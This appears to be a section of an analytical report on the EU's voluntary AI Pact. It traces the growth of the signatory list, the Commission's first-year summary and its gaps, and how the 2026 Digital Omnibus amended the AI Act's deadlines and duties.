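By July 2026 the list of signatories had 250 names, twice as many as in the week of the ceremony. More than half of the growth came in the first six months. The table compares dated copies of the list with the totals the Commission gave at the time.

| Date | Commission's total | Names on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Over a hundred | 116 |
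| About 27 September 2024 | – | 125 |
| 5 April 2025 | About 200 | 193 |
| 15 December 2025 | More than 230 | – |
| July 2026 | More than 230 | 250 |

The list gained about eleven names a month until April 2025 and about four a month after that. In December 2025 the Commission wrote that new signatories "continue to join every week", which roughly matches the growth since April. The pace then dropped. If the Commission's total counted the same entries as the list, fewer than twenty names were added in the next seven months.

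In April 2025 the European Commission gave a total of "about 200", slightly more than the number of names listed below it, perhaps because of rounding or because some names had not been posted yet. By July 2026 the list had 250 entries, but the Commission still gave the total as "more than 230". Aleph Alpha still appears twice, the consultancy PwC has a German and an Italian entry, and IKEA Group is listed alongside Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores. Counting each pair once gives 247.

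### Later joiners and departures

Companies that joined between the ceremony and April 2025 included the French consultancy Capgemini, the insurers Allianz and Generali, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the online marketplace eBay. They brought in more of the financial sector, which the first list had barely covered.

Another 58 names appeared on the list between April 2025 and July 2026. Most belong to little-known firms, but they include the Norwegian energy company Equinor, the Slovenian bank NLB, and Axon, the US maker of Tasers and police body cameras. The British Standards Institution also joined. Like DEKRA and DNV, it sells certification, so it had a commercial interest in the AI Act. A Portuguese law firm and a Czech association of lawyers signed too, although the pledges were aimed at companies that develop or use AI.

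Only one name, The AI Solution Group, disappeared from the list in those fifteen months. The Commission gave no reason, and the company may have closed or changed its name rather than withdrawn. Other signatories may have left before April 2025 without reducing the totals, because new ones would have outnumbered them. The best-known first signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, were all still listed in July 2026.

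None of the prominent absentees had joined by then, not even Meta, which had told Reuters in September 2024 that it was ready to join later, according to Stieffatre. The July list is the latest dated copy available, so a company that signed in the autumn of 2026 would not appear on it. The Pact was still running in October 2026, when the European Commission presented it as a current initiative on its main AI Act page.

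According to the Commission, the whole Pact, including its open network, had 3,265 member companies and organisations in December 2025, but only about 7% of them had signed the pledges. The network had grown more than fourfold since August 2024, when about 700 organisations had shown interest, while the number of signatories had roughly doubled. The network's seven webinars had attracted more than 36,000 views by then, though one person can account for several views.

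### The Commission's account of the first year

The European Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress at an event it held on 15 December 2025. The Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), published the same day, summarised the results. The AI Office had received 105 reports, which described what companies had done and their experience of compliance.

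The Commission also described who the signatories were:

- **Region:** 63% were based in the EU, 23% in the United States and 14% elsewhere.
- **Role:** 63% both provided and deployed AI systems, 18% only deployed them and 14% only provided them. The remaining 5% did neither.
- **Sector:** 37% worked in software, 19% in IT services, 13% in cloud computing or telecoms and 12% in industry or energy. The other 19% came from all remaining sectors.

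More than two-thirds of the signatories therefore came from the technology and telecoms industries. Most of the banks, insurers, hospital suppliers and recruitment agencies, whose use of AI can affect people's lives directly, were in the remaining 19%. The Commission often pointed out that the Pact had attracted companies from many sectors, but most of those sectors had only a few signatories.

According to the Commission, all signatories had started internal processes to meet the three core commitments. It reported the most progress on AI literacy. Companies had run awareness campaigns, designed training for particular groups of staff and written guidelines for everyday use of AI. Many had adapted their existing procedures for complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Larger companies had shared tools and expertise with smaller ones.

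Signatories also reported difficulty making colleagues and business partners aware of the Act, balancing innovation with compliance, and understanding how the Act fits with other laws. They wanted timely standards and guidance, and they worried about how regulators would treat future AI technology. The Commission did not report how many companies raised each problem, or whether small firms had different problems from large ones.

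### What the figures can support

The Commission's claim that all signatories had started work is broader than the evidence it presented. The 105 annual reports came from fewer than half of the more than 230 signatories, and the Commission explained that the rest would report twelve months after joining. It may have learned about the others in workshops or from their applications, but it did not say so.

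The explanation also cannot account for all the missing reports. About 115 companies were on the public list on 25 September 2024, and their twelve months had ended well before December 2025. At least ten of their reports were therefore overdue, unless some companies had reported jointly or left. The number is probably higher, since more companies joined in the autumn of 2024.

Even if the claim is true, a company could have started an "internal process" just by appointing a working group, without adopting a strategy or mapping any systems. The Commission did not say how many companies had finished either task.

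The Commission's claim that more than half of the signatories had gone further is also hard to interpret. Its news article repeated the examples given at the signing, all of which are subjects of the optional pledges. A separate Commission overview illustrated the same "more than 50%" with contributions to literacy training, support for small firms and the adaptation of GDPR procedures. A company could do everything in the overview without keeping a single optional pledge. The Commission had also used the phrase "more than half" at the signing, when it could only have referred to promises, so the figure may still count every company that made additional pledges, whether or not it kept them.

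### Has anyone checked the reports?

The Commission published a summary of the reports. Neither its news article nor its overview mentions an independent check of the reports or a plan to publish them individually. Companies could publish their own, and some spoke about their work in a video on the Commission's page, but selected testimonies cannot show how the average signatory performed.

The signatories' work on AI literacy is the most visible to outsiders. Signatories contributed to the AI Office's public repository of AI literacy practices, which contained more than 40 initiatives from companies and the public sector, collected through two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. The repository shows how contributing organisations train their staff, but not whether the training works or what the other signatories do.

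*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, used a detailed scoring scheme to assess sixteen companies on eight similar voluntary commitments, made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Companies received credit only for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A similar study of the Pact could score the core commitments, which are the same for every signatory. It could not score the optional ones fairly without knowing who had made them, so it would work best for companies such as Lenovo that have announced their choices. Companies map their high-risk systems internally, so a firm that had done this carefully but published nothing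 would score zero for it.

### From feedback to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission said that the signatories' feedback on compliance and its costs had also contributed to the Digital Omnibus on AI, its proposal of 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act.

How much the feedback mattered is difficult to establish. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) mentions the Pact only as one of several initiatives that help companies understand the Act. Its section on consultation lists other sources:

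- three public consultations in the spring of 2025, with 718 responses in total
- a call for evidence in September and October, with 513 responses
- a survey of small and medium-sized companies, with 106 responses
- many meetings with individual stakeholders and discussions with member states

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, likewise attributes the choice of amendments to consultations and "implementation dialogues" led by two commissioners. Signatories could take part in all of these, and their comments in Pact workshops may have reached the same officials. Any annual report submitted after 19 November came too late to shape the proposal, though it could still have influenced the later negotiations.

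The Commission would probably have heard industry's main complaints without the Pact. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE wrote in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025 and had published detailed recommendations that June.

### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III would have begun to apply. The final text differs from the Commission's proposal on several points that concern signatories.

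| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Start linked to the availability of standards or other support | Fixed date of 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Start linked to the availability of standards or other support | Fixed date of 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Commission and member states promote it; general duty on companies ends | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any person's level |
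| Systems in Annex III areas that are exempt from the high-risk rules | No registration in the EU database | Simplified registration |

Companies therefore got more time, but legislators kept two duties that the Commission had wanted to remove. They also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

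Other changes affect work that signatories may already have done. The law now defines a "safety component" more narrowly, so an AI system in a product does not count as one merely because it improves performance or convenience. A manufacturer that mapped its high-risk systems in 2025 may have to revise the list, since some systems may no longer qualify. Providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 also got four more months to meet the duty to mark the systems' output as artificial. Developers that made the corresponding optional pledge in 2024 had promised to work on this well before the law required it.

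The delay also gives companies another year to join the Pact, provided the Commission keeps to its wording. They can sign until the AI Act "fully applies", which the European Parliament's research service expects to happen on 2 August 2028, almost four years after the ceremony in Brussels.

But a late signature would mean much less than an early one. A company that signs in the spring of 2028 will already have a legal duty to support AI literacy, and the rules for Annex III will have applied for several months. Its core pledges would mainly anticipate the rules for AI in regulated products, which apply to only some companies. The Commission could address this by updating the pledges or closing the list early, but it had announced neither by July 2026.

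### Useful evidence or a route to lighter duties?

On a favourable reading, the signatories had influence because they had tried to prepare for the Act and could tell the Commission where it was impractical. Voluntary early work is a sensible way to find such problems. The signatories' complaint about late standards was well founded, and the EU gave the lack of standards and of national authorities as its main reasons for the new dates.

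Critics argued that the Omnibus weakened the law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was lowering standards under the guise of technical simplification and without an impact assessment. *The EU's digital and AI omnibus*, an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, also criticised the lack of a proper assessment and called the projected savings one-sided. The Commission had estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for companies and authorities. It defended the missing assessment by arguing that the changes were technical.

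These criticisms concern the whole reform, but they also raise a difficulty for the Pact. Most of its signatories are companies that the Act regulates, and they have an interest in describing compliance as expensive. The workshops gave signatories regular access to the AI Office, while trade unions and consumer groups had access only through the wider network or public consultations. Because the Commission published no breakdown of the feedback on costs, outsiders cannot check whether it came from a few large companies or many small ones, or whether the figures were realistic.

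The favourable reading is weakest on the literacy duty. The EU justified softening it partly by citing "experience shared by stakeholders", which had supposedly shown that strict obligations did not suit every company. Yet the Commission reported that signatories had made more progress on literacy than on any other commitment. The Pact's published results therefore offer little support for relaxing the duty. They do not prove that it was easy for everyone, since volunteers are likely to be better prepared than other companies, and the EU was especially concerned about small firms.

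Some observers thought companies had gained too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), argued that the Act still demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". The delay even hurt signatories that had prepared for August 2026, because competitors that had waited now had sixteen more months to catch up.
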